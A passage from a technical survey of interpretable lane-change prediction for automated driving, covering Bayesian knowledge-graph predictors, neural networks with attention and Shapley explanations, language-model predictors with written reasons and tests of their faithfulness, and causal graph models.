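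The priors also need care, because just over half of the training samples precede a lane change, a far larger share than in ordinary traffic. This makes false alarms more likely. Three seconds before the crossing, the first version wrongly predicted a lane change for 3% of lane-keeping samples and caught about 91% of the lane changes. At those rates, 900 lane-keeping samples and 100 lane-change samples would produce 27 false alarms and about 91 correct warnings, a precision of about 77%. The published precision for lane changes is above 95% because more than 40% of the test samples were lane changes.

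### What a person can check

Seven inputs with three categories each make 21 categories. The first version needs one probability for each category under each of the three manoeuvres, plus three priors, which makes 66 numbers. After training, these numbers determine every prediction, and they would fit on a single page.

An engineer could use that page to test whether the predictor behaves sensibly. For example, high risk from the left follower should be less probable before a left lane change than before lane keeping. If it isn't, the predictor has learned something wrong or misleading. The attention weights in KLEP don't allow this check.

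Storing the probabilities would also make prediction faster. The full calculation took 0.455 s per prediction on a laptop, and a car at 33 m/s travels 15 m in that time. Looking up seven probabilities for each manoeuvre and multiplying them would take almost no time.

It is much harder to check where the 66 numbers come from. The Alcalá predictor derives a probability such as P(high risk ahead | left) from the distance between vectors, and none of the 100 numbers in a vector has a plain meaning. The more obvious method is to count how many of the left changes in the training data had high risk ahead, which anyone with the data could repeat.

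The triples the predictor scores for this purpose, such as (highRiskPreceding, INTENTION_IS, LLC), are not in the graph. The training and validation sets contain 353,736 triples, exactly nine for each of the 39,304 moments, which leaves none for triples of this kind. In the training data, highRiskPreceding appears only as the object of PRECEDING_TTC_IS. The predictor therefore has to extrapolate from the positions of the vectors. This can still work, because categories that often occur with left changes should end up in suitable positions, but the result is not a measured frequency.

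*From Latent to Lucid* (Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes the scores of such models as a way to rank triples by plausibility. These scores don't have to obey the laws of probability. For example, the probabilities of high, medium and low risk ahead of a left change should add up to 1, but TransE does not ensure that they do. We therefore can't assume that an output of 78% means 78 out of 100 such drivers will move left. Manzour and colleagues do not report a calibration test that would check this.

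Wehner and colleagues also note that models of this type have been criticised as black boxes. They developed a post-hoc method that finds the training triples with the most similar vectors and looks for patterns in the facts around them. Nobody seems to have applied it to lane changes, but the need for such a method shows that the vectors are hard to interpret even when the graph is readable.

Manzour and colleagues also replaced TransE with ComplEx, a scoring method that combines the vectors by multiplication, and kept the same graph and Bayesian step. F1 three seconds before the crossing fell from 93.6% to 12%, about what a model that always predicted a right change would score on their test set. The parts a person could read were the same in both versions, so the drop must come from the opaque part, the vectors and how they are combined.

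Comparing the predictor with a version that uses counted probabilities would show whether the vectors are worth this loss of transparency. That version would use the same words and Bayes' rule, and an engineer could check every step. None of the Alcalá papers reports this comparison. The closest is by Manzour Hussien and colleagues, who compared the predictor with an ordinary decision tree. The tree scored less than two points lower up to three seconds before the crossing, and about seven points lower at four seconds.

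### Twelve inputs and 50 simulated crashes

Left lane changes in highD are most common at medium risk. The target in the example has a TTC of 3 s, and few highD drivers let theirs fall that low. A predictor trained only on highD therefore has few examples to learn from of what drivers do when a warning matters most.

For their 2025 paper, Manzour and colleagues created a dataset of such situations called CRASH (CARLA Risky-lane-change Anticipation in Simulated Highways). They watched dashcam videos of real crashes and near-crashes, but these do not include the vehicles' speeds or positions, so they rebuilt similar scenes in the CARLA simulator, where they could record both. CRASH has 50 scenes, 25 with a left lane change and 25 with a right lane change, and each ends in a collision or near-crash.

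The 2025 version of the predictor has twelve inputs:

- the target's lateral speed and lateral acceleration
- its lane, on a road with two or three lanes
- its position within the lane (near the left marking, near the right marking or in the centre)
- its time headway
- the same five TTC values as before
- the lane with the highest attraction score
- the lane with the largest gap ahead

The new inputs fix some of the problems with the first version. Time headway shows when a driver is following too closely at a steady speed, and the lane input shows whether there is a lane on the left. The new inputs also add more overlap, for example between headway and TTC, which the predictor still treats as independent. An engineer would have to check 117 probabilities instead of 66, which is still manageable.

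The table shows F1 in per cent by time before the lane change.

| Training data | Test data | 0–1 s | 1–2 s | 2–3 s | 3–4 s | 0–4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD and CRASH | CRASH | 99.3 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 81.8 | 91.5 |
| highD and CRASH | highD | 95.5 | 95.8 | 92.4 | 76.0 | 90.0 |
| highD and CRASH | Both | 95.7 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 89.4 |
| highD only | CRASH | 89.3 | 36.1 | 30.6 | 21.9 | 50.7 |

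The paper's main results are 91.5% for risky lane changes and 90.0% for "safe" ones, which is its term for the lane changes in highD. Both results cover the whole four seconds before the lane change. At three to four seconds before the change, the scores are 81.8% and 76.0%.

The comparison table in the 2026 causal study lists the same model's highD scores as 95.5%, 95.8%, 98.1% and 76.0%. These match the 2025 paper except for the third, which the paper gives as 92.4%. The lower value is almost certainly correct, because the four scores then average 89.9%, close to the published 90.0%, whereas with 98.1% they would average 91.4%. The 98.1% was probably copied by mistake from the row above, where a predictor based on a large language model has the same score for the same interval.

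In the last row of the results, the predictor trained without CRASH still recognises most risky lane changes in the last second, when the target is usually moving sideways, but its F1 falls to 36.1% one second earlier. Unlike highD, CRASH contains dangerous lane changes and simulated vehicles, so the predictor may have failed because it had not been trained on dangerous scenes or because simulated cars move differently from real ones. Testing it on ordinary lane changes in CARLA would help to separate the two explanations.

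Fifty scenes is also a very small sample. The paper does not state how they were divided between training and testing. If ten were kept for testing, getting one of them completely wrong would lower recall by about ten points. A scene provides many frames, but they show the same vehicles in nearly the same positions, so they add little independent evidence. Since every scene ends in a lane change, CRASH can't show how often the predictor would raise a false alarm when a driver gets dangerously close to a truck and then brakes.

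Manzour and colleagues also ran the predictor on real videos of risky lane changes. In one, it predicted a left lane change three seconds before it happened. This is encouraging, but a few selected clips can't establish how reliable the predictor is. The team used the twelve-input version again in the 2026 driving tests in CARLA.

### Explanations in sentences

The Alcalá group added a system that explains each prediction in ordinary sentences, because a passenger or an accident investigator may not want to read a table of probabilities. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a large language model along with the question.

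Here the documents are the triples in the knowledge graph, divided into one chunk for each recorded moment. The system works in four steps:

1. It combines the words that describe the target with the predicted manoeuvre to form a query.
2. It converts the query into a vector and finds the chunks with the most similar vectors. (These come from a separate text model, not from TransE.)
3. It adds these chunks and a set of instructions to the query.
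4. GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, writes the explanation.

For vehicle 638, the query would include high risk ahead, high risk from the right follower, low risk from the left follower, and a predicted left lane change. GPT-4 might write that the driver will move left to avoid the slow vehicle ahead, because the right lane is dangerous and the left lane is free.

That would be a sensible account of the scene, but it would not report the calculation, because the query contains the inputs and the result but none of the probabilities that connect them. The query omits that the risk ahead multiplied the odds of "left" against "keep" by six and the risk on the right by only 1.2, so GPT-4 could easily present the two as equally important. The query also omits how close the decision was, so GPT-4 might explain a prediction at 45% as confidently as one at 95%.

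Manzour and colleagues argue that retrieval makes the explanations more reliable by basing them on recorded data that people can verify. The retrieved chunks do make GPT-4 less likely to invent things, and a reader could look up the similar cases. But the predicted manoeuvre is part of the query, so the search will tend to favour past cases with the same outcome. It is less likely to return cases in which a driver faced the same risks and stayed in the lane, although these would be the most useful for judging whether the prediction was sound.

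A simple test would be to give the system the wrong manoeuvre. If GPT-4 wrote an equally convincing explanation of why vehicle 638 was about to move right, its explanations would be of little use for finding errors. The Alcalá papers give examples of explanations they describe as clear and reasonable, but do not report such a test.

The Bayesian step allows a more faithful explanation without a language model. A program could insert the largest ratios from the table into a fixed sentence, such as "Left change, 78%: high risk ahead makes this six times as likely relative to staying in the lane." The sentence would be less fluent than GPT-4's, but an engineer could check its figures against the calculation.

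## Neural predictors and the explanations added to them

Most recent lane-change predictors are neural networks, and none of them can be summarized in a page of 66 probabilities, as the Alcalá group's predictor can. They learn their own features from a few seconds of traffic data. Researchers then add explanations, either scores for each input or written reasons. Many of these explanations are plausible, but few studies test whether they match what the network calculated.

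### Three ways to process two seconds of traffic

De Cristofaro and colleagues trained a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a transformer on the same highD data. Each network receives a table with one row per frame and one column for each of the 36 positions, distances and speeds. A two-second window has 50 rows.

The recurrent network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM). It works through the table row by row and updates a stored state:

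new state = forget gate × old state + input gate × new content

The network calculates the gates and the new content from the current row and its own previous output. Each gate lies between 0 and 1. If the old state is 0.8, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the new content 0.4, the new state is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.92. A forget gate near zero erases almost everything from earlier frames. After the last row, a final layer turns the result into three probabilities.

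The convolutional network slides short filters down each column. In the best version, a filter covers five frames, or 0.2 s. Training sets the filter's weights. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1 subtracts the first value from the last, so on the column for lateral position it measures sideways movement. Each filter covers only one column at a time, so the network combines information about different vehicles only in its last layers.

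The transformer first combines the 36 numbers in each frame into 128 new ones. It then compares every frame with every other and replaces each with a weighted average of them all. The best version does this 16 times in parallel, so a two-second window of 50 frames produces 16 × 50 × 50 = 40,000 attention weights per prediction.

The table shows the accuracy of the best network of each type with a two-second window, in per cent.

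| Horizon | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 94.4 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| 4 s | 89.6 | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| 5 s | 81.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| 6 s | 78.5 | 81.4 | 83.9 |

The comparison may be unfair to the recurrent network. The published settings list a size of 2 for each of its two layers. If that figure is literal, the network has to summarize the movements of nine vehicles in two numbers.

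A longer window did not clearly help. At a 6 s horizon, the transformer's accuracy fell from 85.2% with a one-second window to 82.8% with a three-second window. But a longer window also leaves fewer usable examples, which may account for the drop.

About half of the test examples were lane changes. With a two-second window and a six-second horizon, the transformer identified 805 of 974 lane changes and raised 148 false alarms in 997 lane-keeping examples. At those rates, a sample of 900 lane-keeping moments and 100 moments that precede a lane change would produce about 134 false alarms and 83 correct warnings.

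One of the 36 inputs is the target's position along the filmed road. That position means nothing on other roads, but a network could use it to learn where drivers tend to change lanes on the filmed stretches. De Cristofaro and colleagues did not test their networks on another dataset, so the accuracy figures can't rule out that they did this. A good explanation method should be able to reveal such a shortcut.

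### From the dual transformer to DSiGAT

In 2023, Gao and colleagues published the dual transformer, which uses one transformer to predict the manoeuvre and another to predict the path. Other researchers have often used it as a benchmark. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* compares it with DSiGAT, the 2026 graph network described earlier, on the same test scenes. The dual transformer scored 86.0% in accuracy on Interstate 80 and 87.0% in F1 for left changes three seconds ahead on highD, both about four points below DSiGAT.

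The dual transformer may have been at a disadvantage here. Its predicted paths on highD were off by 4.89 m at four seconds, while assuming constant velocity gave an error of 4.67 m. A network designed to predict paths should easily beat the constant-velocity assumption, so this version was probably not working as well as it could.

DSiGAT's failures are mostly borderline cases. In the published examples, it predicted a lane change for cars that drifted a little and then stayed in their lane. An engineer would need an explanation of the network's output to find out whether the drift or something in the surrounding traffic caused such an error.

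### What makes a network a black box

Anyone with the trained file for a "black box" network can look up every weight and repeat every multiplication, but the intermediate numbers are hard to interpret because they don't correspond to named quantities. In De Cristofaro and colleagues' best transformer, the matrices that prepare the frames for comparison include 3 × 128 × 128 = 49,152 weights, and none of them represents a gap or a closing speed.

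The effect of each input also depends on the others. A slightly faster truck ahead might lower the probability of a left change in one scene and raise it in another. A short table can't summarize these effects, and there are too many combinations of inputs to test them all. Even if each of the 36 inputs in a single frame could take only two values, there would be 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion.

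### Attention weights

A network with attention already calculates its attention weights, so displaying them takes almost no extra work. In *Attention-based Lane Change Prediction*, Scheel, Nagaraja and colleagues (2019) built a recurrent network that assigns a weight to each of five groups of inputs: the target's own motion, the vehicles in its lane, those on its left, those on its right, and the road layout. The network also weights the frames of the last two seconds.

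Raw weights can mislead because the groups have different scales. A weight of 0.6 on an input of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on an input of 2 contributes 0.4. Scheel and colleagues therefore calculate how much the probability of the predicted manoeuvre would change if each weight changed slightly. Unlike a raw weight, this measure can be negative, so it shows whether a group counts for or against the prediction.

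For a car about to leave a merging lane, the explanation is a bar chart in which the road layout counts strongly towards "left". In another scene, the target vehicle is closing fast on a vehicle ahead, and the vehicles in its lane count against "keep" and later towards "left". When Scheel and colleagues removed the vehicle ahead, the contribution of the vehicles in that lane changed sign.

This is better evidence than a chart that looks sensible, because Scheel and colleagues changed the scene and the explanation changed in the right direction. However, the network ended up predicting "left" in both versions, so the vehicle ahead cannot have been necessary for the prediction, although the chart for the first version might suggest it was. They also show only a few scenes of this kind, which they made by moving vehicles in real recordings.

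Attention weights would be even less informative in the transformer of De Cristofaro and colleagues. They apply to whole frames in which the network has already combined information from all nine vehicles, so they could identify a moment but not the truck. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier research showing that attention weights often don't correlate with other measures of importance.

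### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the inputs. The value of input i is the average change in the output when i joins the inputs already present, taken over every possible order of joining:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that excludes i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when the model receives only the inputs in S.

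Suppose a model gives a left change a 10% probability from the target's own motion alone. Adding the truck ahead raises this to 50%, adding only a fast car behind on the left lowers it to 4%, and adding both gives 20%. The truck adds 40 points if added first and 16 if added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 28. The car's value is the average of −6 and −30, or −18. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the starting and final probabilities, so the explanation would be "Left change 20%: truck ahead +28, car behind on the left −18, starting from 10%".

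An exact calculation for eight neighbours requires 2⁸ = 256 runs of the model, so with many inputs researchers use a random sample of the possible orders. They also have to decide how to leave a vehicle out. Replacing the truck with a default value may produce a scene that never occurs on a road, for which the model's output may be meaningless.

The starting value is another choice. *Explaining a Machine-Learning Lane Change Model With Maximum Entropy Shapley Values* (2023) explains a boosted-tree model of lane-change decisions by starting from the point of greatest uncertainty, which would be 50% with two possible outcomes, and showing how the inputs move the model from there to a decision. The method also helped trace wrong predictions to defects in the model or to a lack of similar examples. In the example above, a different starting point would give different values for the truck and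 the car even if the model stayed the same.

The main advantage of Shapley values is that they come from running the model itself on altered inputs. They have exposed problems that accuracy scores do not show. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) found that, on popular benchmarks, path-prediction networks did not use interactions between road users, although they could learn to do so from more suitable data. According to Jost and colleagues, random dummy road users in that study received almost the same Shapley values as real neighbours.

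Jost and colleagues examined newer path predictors on two large datasets recorded by test vehicles. They calculated how much each neighbour improved or worsened prediction accuracy. A few neighbours improved accuracy, but many worsened it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Which neighbours helped also varied significantly when the team retrained the same kind of network from a different random start.

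Because of this instability, Shapley values could attribute the same prediction to different vehicles in two networks with similar accuracy, and each explanation could be correct for its own network. A Shapley value therefore can't show why the driver changed lanes. The method of Jost and colleagues also needs the path the vehicle later took, so engineers can use it to find faults in recordings, but an ego vehicle can't use it on the road.

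### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a network's output score among the units of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. If a unit has a score of 0.9 because it received 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1 from three others, those three receive relevance of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1.

*Explainable Online Lane Change Predictions on a Digital Twin* (Wehner, Powlesland and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the recurrent network of Patel and colleagues. It used live data from a stretch of motorway near Munich, where roadside cameras track every vehicle. The network receives seven measurements for each of seven vehicles in four frames, so each prediction has 196 relevance values.

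Drivers could not make sense of 196 numbers, so Wehner and colleagues combine them over time into two values per vehicle, one for movement and one for position. The display shows the three most relevant values as names and icons, with colours indicating their strength. For a lane change to the left, it might show the target vehicle's movement, the position of the vehicle ahead and the movement of a vehicle on the left.

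In such a display, "position" also includes the number of lanes on each side, so a driver couldn't tell whether the gap or the road layout mattered. Each combined value is the average of three or four relevance values, so the combined values no longer add up to the network's output.

Another problem is that the method assigns no relevance to the gates of a recurrent network, on the grounds that they only control the flow of information. If a fast car behind on the left causes a forget gate to erase the signal from the slow truck ahead, that car may have determined the prediction, but its effect through the gate would receive no relevance.

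Wehner and colleagues tested whether the explanations reflect the network's behaviour. They took 2,315 examples, spread evenly over the three manoeuvres, and kept those the network classified correctly. They then hid the inputs step by step, starting with those the explanations ranked most relevant. If the explanations are faithful, accuracy should drop faster than when inputs are hidden at random. One version of relevance propagation did worse than random after nine steps. Their own version did much better, but Integrated Gradients did better still. This method gradually changes the input from a neutral starting point to its real value and adds up the effects on the output.

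This is the most systematic test discussed here of explanations for a lane-change network. Its ranking of the methods by average performance is useful for choosing one, but the explanation of any particular prediction could still be wrong. Hiding an input also creates unnatural scenes, as it does when computing Shapley values.

### Templates and motifs

Other researchers restrict the model itself so that a person can read its parts. In *Interpretable Early Prediction of Lane Changes Using a Constrained Neural Network Architecture*, Gallitz, De Candido and colleagues (2021) build a network from templates and limit the weights it can learn. Automatically generated rules describe each template. A template might stand for a shrinking gap ahead combined with a free lane on the left. They report that the network could predict lane changes significantly earlier than recurrent networks from other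 studies while keeping false alarms low.

*Interpretable Classifiers Based on Time-Series Motifs for Lane Change Prediction* (2023) instead uses motifs, which are short sequences of real driving that represent typical behaviour. A search program finds the motifs. Several nearest-neighbour classifiers then each find the motifs most similar to a new driving sequence and take a vote among them, and a final step combines the classifiers' results. The explanation could be that four of the five most similar motifs came before a left lane change, and an engineer could plot all five next to the new sequence.

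Here the explanation is part of the calculation, so no separate test is needed to show that the motifs affected the result. Similarity can still be hard to interpret. If the program reduces two seconds of several measurements to a single distance, two sequences may count as similar because their speeds match, even if their gaps to the vehicles ahead are quite different. The classifier performed about as well as common opaque methods.

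The idea also works for the ego vehicle's decisions. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Decision-Making Framework for Autonomous Lane-Change* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines a neural network with fuzzy rules, which use graded categories such as "fairly close". An engineer can trace each decision to the rules behind it.

### LC-LLM: a prediction with written reasons

A language model can explain its predictions in ordinary sentences. *LC-LLM* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats lane-change prediction as a text task. The prompt gives the number of lanes, the target vehicle's path over the past two seconds, its speed and type, and the type, speed and distance of up to eight neighbouring vehicles. The model outputs a list of notable features, a likely behaviour, the predicted manoeuvre and the target's predicted position at each of the next four seconds.

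The model is the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. Peng and colleagues froze its weights and trained a much smaller set of added weights on 144,000 examples from highD. Without this training, the model's macro F1 on the balanced test set was 21%, compared with 17% for always giving the same answer, so its general knowledge of driving was of little use on its own.

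The table shows macro F1 in per cent by time before the crossing.

| Model | 0–1 s | 1–2 s | 2–3 s | 3–4 s | 0–4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 93.1 | 91.3 | 84.9 | 74.0 | 85.9 |
| Transformer | 93.8 | 91.7 | 86.2 | 79.0 | 87.7 |
| LC-LLM | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 93.0 | 97.1 |

The advantage at three to four seconds is 14 points, which Peng and colleagues report as a 17.7% improvement. This is large, but the competing models look weak. One of them, a rebuilt dual transformer, missed about 9% of left changes in the last second, when the cars were plainly moving sideways. De Cristofaro and colleagues' much simpler transformer was about 97% accurate over three seconds.

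The test set is also less varied than it seems. Its 16,000 lane-change examples come from ten recordings. If the 5,600 complete lane changes in highD are spread evenly over its 60 recordings, those ten contain about 930, so each lane change would have supplied about 17 examples on average.

### Where the reasons come from

The highD dataset doesn't include drivers' reasons for their manoeuvres, so Peng and colleagues wrote a program to label them. It marks a slower vehicle ahead as "blocked", a faster one as "free", and a sideways speed above 1.5 km/h as significant. It then picks one of eight behaviours to fit the recorded manoeuvre. Left changes that fit no other category are labelled "irregular left lane change", which doesn't explain why the driver changed lanes.

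In one published example, a truck is 21 m ahead of the target vehicle at 87 km/h, and a car is 13 m behind it on the left at 121 km/h. LC-LLM predicts a left change for overtaking because the lane ahead is blocked and the left lane is free ahead. But the predicted path starts at about 91 km/h, so the car would draw level after about 1.5 s. The target moves only 0.24 m sideways in the first two seconds and pulls out once the car has passed.

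That car explains the timing of the lane change, but it is missing from the written reasons. The labelling program compares speeds only for the vehicles directly ahead, ahead on the left and ahead on the right. It therefore never labels a fast vehicle behind on the left as notable, even though such a vehicle is one of the most important obstacles to a left change.

Peng and colleagues scored the model's reasons against the labels for 100 examples, deducting 10 points for each wrong, missing or extra feature and 50 for a wrong behaviour. The reasons scored 97.2 out of 100. The model therefore reproduces the labels very well, though the labelling program itself would have scored 100. The score doesn't measure whether the model used those reasons to make its prediction.

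LC-LLM generates its reasons before its prediction, so the prediction could depend on them. A simple test would be to change "Ahead is blocked" to "Ahead is free" in the reasons, keep the prompt the same, and check whether the predicted manoeuvre changes. Peng and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Faster language models

LC-LLM takes 26.7 s to process 32 examples together, which is far too slow for predicting four seconds ahead. The recurrent network takes 0.011 s and the transformer takes 0.014 s. *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists other models that write out reasons for a path, including GPT-Driver and CoT-Drive.

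Cao, Shi and Xu (2025), in *SAM-LLM*, made the approach faster with a smaller Llama model and shorter answers. For a lane change, their model outputs the sideways distance, duration, initial sideways speed and change in forward speed instead of a list of points. It takes 0.75 s to answer, compared with 1.63 s for a version of LC-LLM that outputs 20 points. A car at 33 m/s still travels about 25 m in 0.75 s.

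Cao and colleagues describe SAM-LLM's accuracy of 98.73% as state of the art. Based on their class-by-class figures, it classified 2,731 of 2,766 examples correctly, one fewer than the 20-point version of LC-LLM. Both models predict at the moment the target crosses the lane boundary, so they are recognizing a lane change already well under way.

The four quantities are easy to check, and one of them fails the check. The sideways path is

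y(t) = v₀t + [(W − 2v₀D) ÷ π] × sin(πt ÷ 2D)

where W is the sideways distance, D the duration and v₀ the initial sideways speed. But the slope of this formula at time zero is W ÷ 2D, whatever the value of v₀. With W = 3.6 m and D = 4 s, the initial speed is always 0.45 m/s. In the formula as printed, v₀ is the sideways speed at the end. This may be a misprint, but a reader can find it in a few lines of algebra, which would be impossible with a weight inside the language model. The written reasons have the same weakness as LC-LLM's, since they also come from rule-based labels and Cao and colleagues don't test whether they affect the prediction.

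### Testing whether the reasons matter

The best tests of written reasons use models that plan the ego vehicle's path from camera images. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons given by four such models and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase, to allow for the effect of wording alone. They also blanked out the cameras to see how much the path could move.

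Alpamayo-1.5, a model from Nvidia, responded most to the content of its reasons. Rewriting the stated decision moved its path an average of 0.64 m more than paraphrasing it did, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more when Manalu and colleagues deleted the reasons or replaced them with meaningless filler than when they changed their meaning.

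Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction given in the unedited reasons with the side on which the path ended. The two matched in only 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, slightly below chance, and in 187 of 202 cases for AutoVLA on one dataset. AutoVLA's text therefore describes its path well, even though what the text says has little influence on the path. The measure may partly explain the low figure for Alpamayo-1.5, because a small move to the left on a road that bends right could still end on the right.

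In another test, they removed an object named in the reasons from the images. The new reasons no longer mentioned it, but the path didn't always follow the newly stated manoeuvre. Reasons can therefore change correctly with the scene and still be wrong about the action.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link between a model's stated reasons and its path. Replacing the reasons with instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate led to nearly identical paths as long as the model had camera images or the vehicle's recent motion. The study found that the text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5, whereas Manalu and colleagues found a modest one. The two studies edited the text differently, which may account for the disagreement. In both, the images influenced the path far more than the text did.

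These results show that fluent, relevant reasons are not enough, but they don't transfer directly to LC-LLM, which receives its scene as text and writes its reasons and its answer in one sequence. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some models produce the text and the path separately, both from the same image features. It also warns that shortening the reasoning for speed may keep the performance gain but lose the link between reasons and action.

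A model can learn to give more faithful reasons for its decisions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. Its training method improved faithfulness by 18% over training on path errors alone and by a small margin, 4%, over the best existing alignment method, while driving performance remained competitive.

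### Choosing a readable model from the start

An opaque model with an added explanation requires evidence that its predictions are good and that its explanations are faithful. A readable model requires only evidence of good predictions, because its explanation is the calculation. When a motif classifier wrongly predicts a lane change, an engineer can find the motifs responsible and remove or replace them. If an opaque model makes the same error, and its explanation is an attention chart or a paragraph of reasons, the engineer first has to work out whether the explanation is wrong.

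The argument is strongest for motorway data like highD, where the inputs are already named quantities such as gaps and speeds, so a neural network isn't needed to extract them. Readable models are also close enough to neural networks in accuracy to be a realistic choice, as discussed in a later section.

A readable predictor can't work directly from raw images, because a single pixel has no meaning for driving and no one can write a useful threshold for it. A neural network has to turn the pixels into vehicles and lanes, and that step will remain opaque. A readable predictor can still use the resulting list of vehicles, but only if the list includes everything that matters. If the image network outputs only positions and speeds, for example, the predictor can't take a flashing indicator into account.

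Dense traffic causes a different problem because many vehicles interact at once. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* argues that hand-picked features limited how well earlier readable models could represent long sequences and complex interactions. Six vehicles can have up to 30 directed links per frame, or 900 over three seconds at ten frames a second. A set of rules that covered all of them would be too long to read in practice. An engineer could simplify the scene to the leader and the nearest gaps, but when several drivers compete for the same space, this may discard the interaction that determines who moves.

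## Causal models that trace why a manoeuvre is predicted

When a car approaches a truck and a model predicts a left lane change, Shapley values may show that time to collision contributed most to the prediction. But they can't show whether the time to collision was low because the gap was small or because the truck was slow, or whether dense traffic caused both.

In their 2026 causal study, Manzour and colleagues link the inputs to one another as well as to the manoeuvre. Their model contains chains of arrows such as

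speed difference → TTC → left lane change

where each arrow is meant to run from a cause to its effect. They do not claim to have found the real causes of lane changes, only effects that hold within the graph their model has learned.

### Observing a critical TTC and setting one

The observed association is the share of lane changes among recorded moments with a critical TTC (below 4 s). The effect of an intervention is how likely a lane change would be if the TTC were set to critical and the rest of the traffic stayed the same. The two can differ when a confounder, such as traffic density, influences both the TTC and the manoeuvre.

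Suppose 1,000 recorded moments divide as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Traffic | Moments | With critical TTC | Lane changes among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 500 | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Light | 500 | 50 | 35 (70%) |

Of the 250 moments with a critical TTC, 95 precede a lane change, or 38%. Most of these moments come from dense traffic, where drivers often have no room to move over. If all 1,000 moments had a critical TTC, we would expect 30% of the dense half and 70% of the light half to precede a lane change, which makes 50%. In general,

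P(change | do(critical TTC)) = Σ P(change | critical TTC, density) × P(density)

where the sum runs over the levels of density and "do" marks an intervention. The formula gives the right answer here because density is the only confounder and the data include it.

An analyst has to hold confounders fixed but let mediators vary. If the speed difference affects the manoeuvre only through TTC, then TTC is a mediator, and comparing only moments with the same TTC would make the speed difference look irrelevant. The analyst therefore needs a graph that shows which variables are confounders and which are mediators.

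### Forty-seven variables and a matrix of forbidden arrows

Manzour and colleagues' model uses 47 variables, all expressed as worded categories like those in the earlier Alcalá predictors. They cover the target's motion, its lane, the speed limit, rush hour, traffic density, and the gap, speed and TTC for surrounding vehicles. If a position is empty, the model labels its measurements "not applicable", which avoids the misleading default distances of numerical models.

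With the manoeuvre as a 48th variable, there are 48 × 47 = 2,256 possible arrows. Recordings alone often don't show which way an arrow points, because many graphs can imply the same pattern of independence in the data (*From Statistical to Causal Learning*, 2022). For example, density → gap → TTC and TTC → gap → density both imply that density adds nothing to a prediction of TTC once the gap is known.

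Experts therefore fill in a constraint matrix, which has one entry for each possible arrow and either forbids it or leaves it open. They apply three kinds of rule:

- **Time:** the future manoeuvre can't cause anything in the present scene.
- **Context:** rush hour may affect traffic density, but density can't make it rush hour.
- **Definition:** the gap and the speed difference may point to TTC, but TTC can't point to them.

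The matrix doesn't require the graph to include any particular arrow. The team also asked a large language model about some pairs, such as rush hour and density, but the experts made the final decisions.

The DECI algorithm then learns the graph from the arrows that remain open. Geffner, Antoran and colleagues (2022) designed it in *Deep End-to-end Causal Inference* to learn the arrows and the strength of their effects together. Each variable depends on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. For variables described in words, a neural network turns the parents' categories into a probability for each category of the child. In an example from the lane-change study, a small gap and a faster target give the TTC a 72% probability of being "critical", 20% of being "cautious" and 8% of being "safe".

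Training favours graphs that make the recorded data probable and penalizes unnecessary arrows and loops. If G is a table with a 1 for each arrow and a 0 elsewhere, the loop measure is

h(G) = tr(exp(G)) − number of variables

The exponential adds up routes of every length along the arrows, giving longer ones less weight, and the trace (tr) keeps only the routes that return to their starting point. A graph without loops, such as the finished one, has h = 0, while two variables that point to each other give about 1.09.

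To simulate an intervention, DECI removes every arrow into the chosen variable, fixes its category and recalculates everything downstream.

Manzour and colleagues show a representative part of their graph. Rush hour points to density, which points to the gap, the speeds of the target and the vehicle ahead, and the manoeuvre. The two speeds point to the speed difference. The speed difference and the gap both point to TTC, which points to the manoeuvre. The experts built in some of this sensible-looking structure. For example, the matrix forbids arrows from the manoeuvre back to the traffic, so their absence is not evidence of successful learning. The arrow from gap to TTC is slightly better evidence, since DECI could have left it out.

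### Tracing a chain back from the manoeuvre

The explanation starts at the predicted manoeuvre and works backwards. For each direct parent, it calculates

lift = P(manoeuvre | do(parent's observed category)) − P(manoeuvre)

It picks out parents with a large positive lift and repeats the calculation to find what explains their categories. Manzour and colleagues illustrate this with made-up probabilities:

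1. A left change has a baseline probability of 0.24. Setting the TTC to the vehicle ahead to "critical" raises it to 0.43, a lift of 0.19.
2. A critical TTC has a baseline probability of 0.18. Setting the speed difference to "target much faster" raises it to 0.62, a lift of 0.44.

The explanation is that the target is much faster than the vehicle ahead, so the time to collision is critical, which favours a left change.

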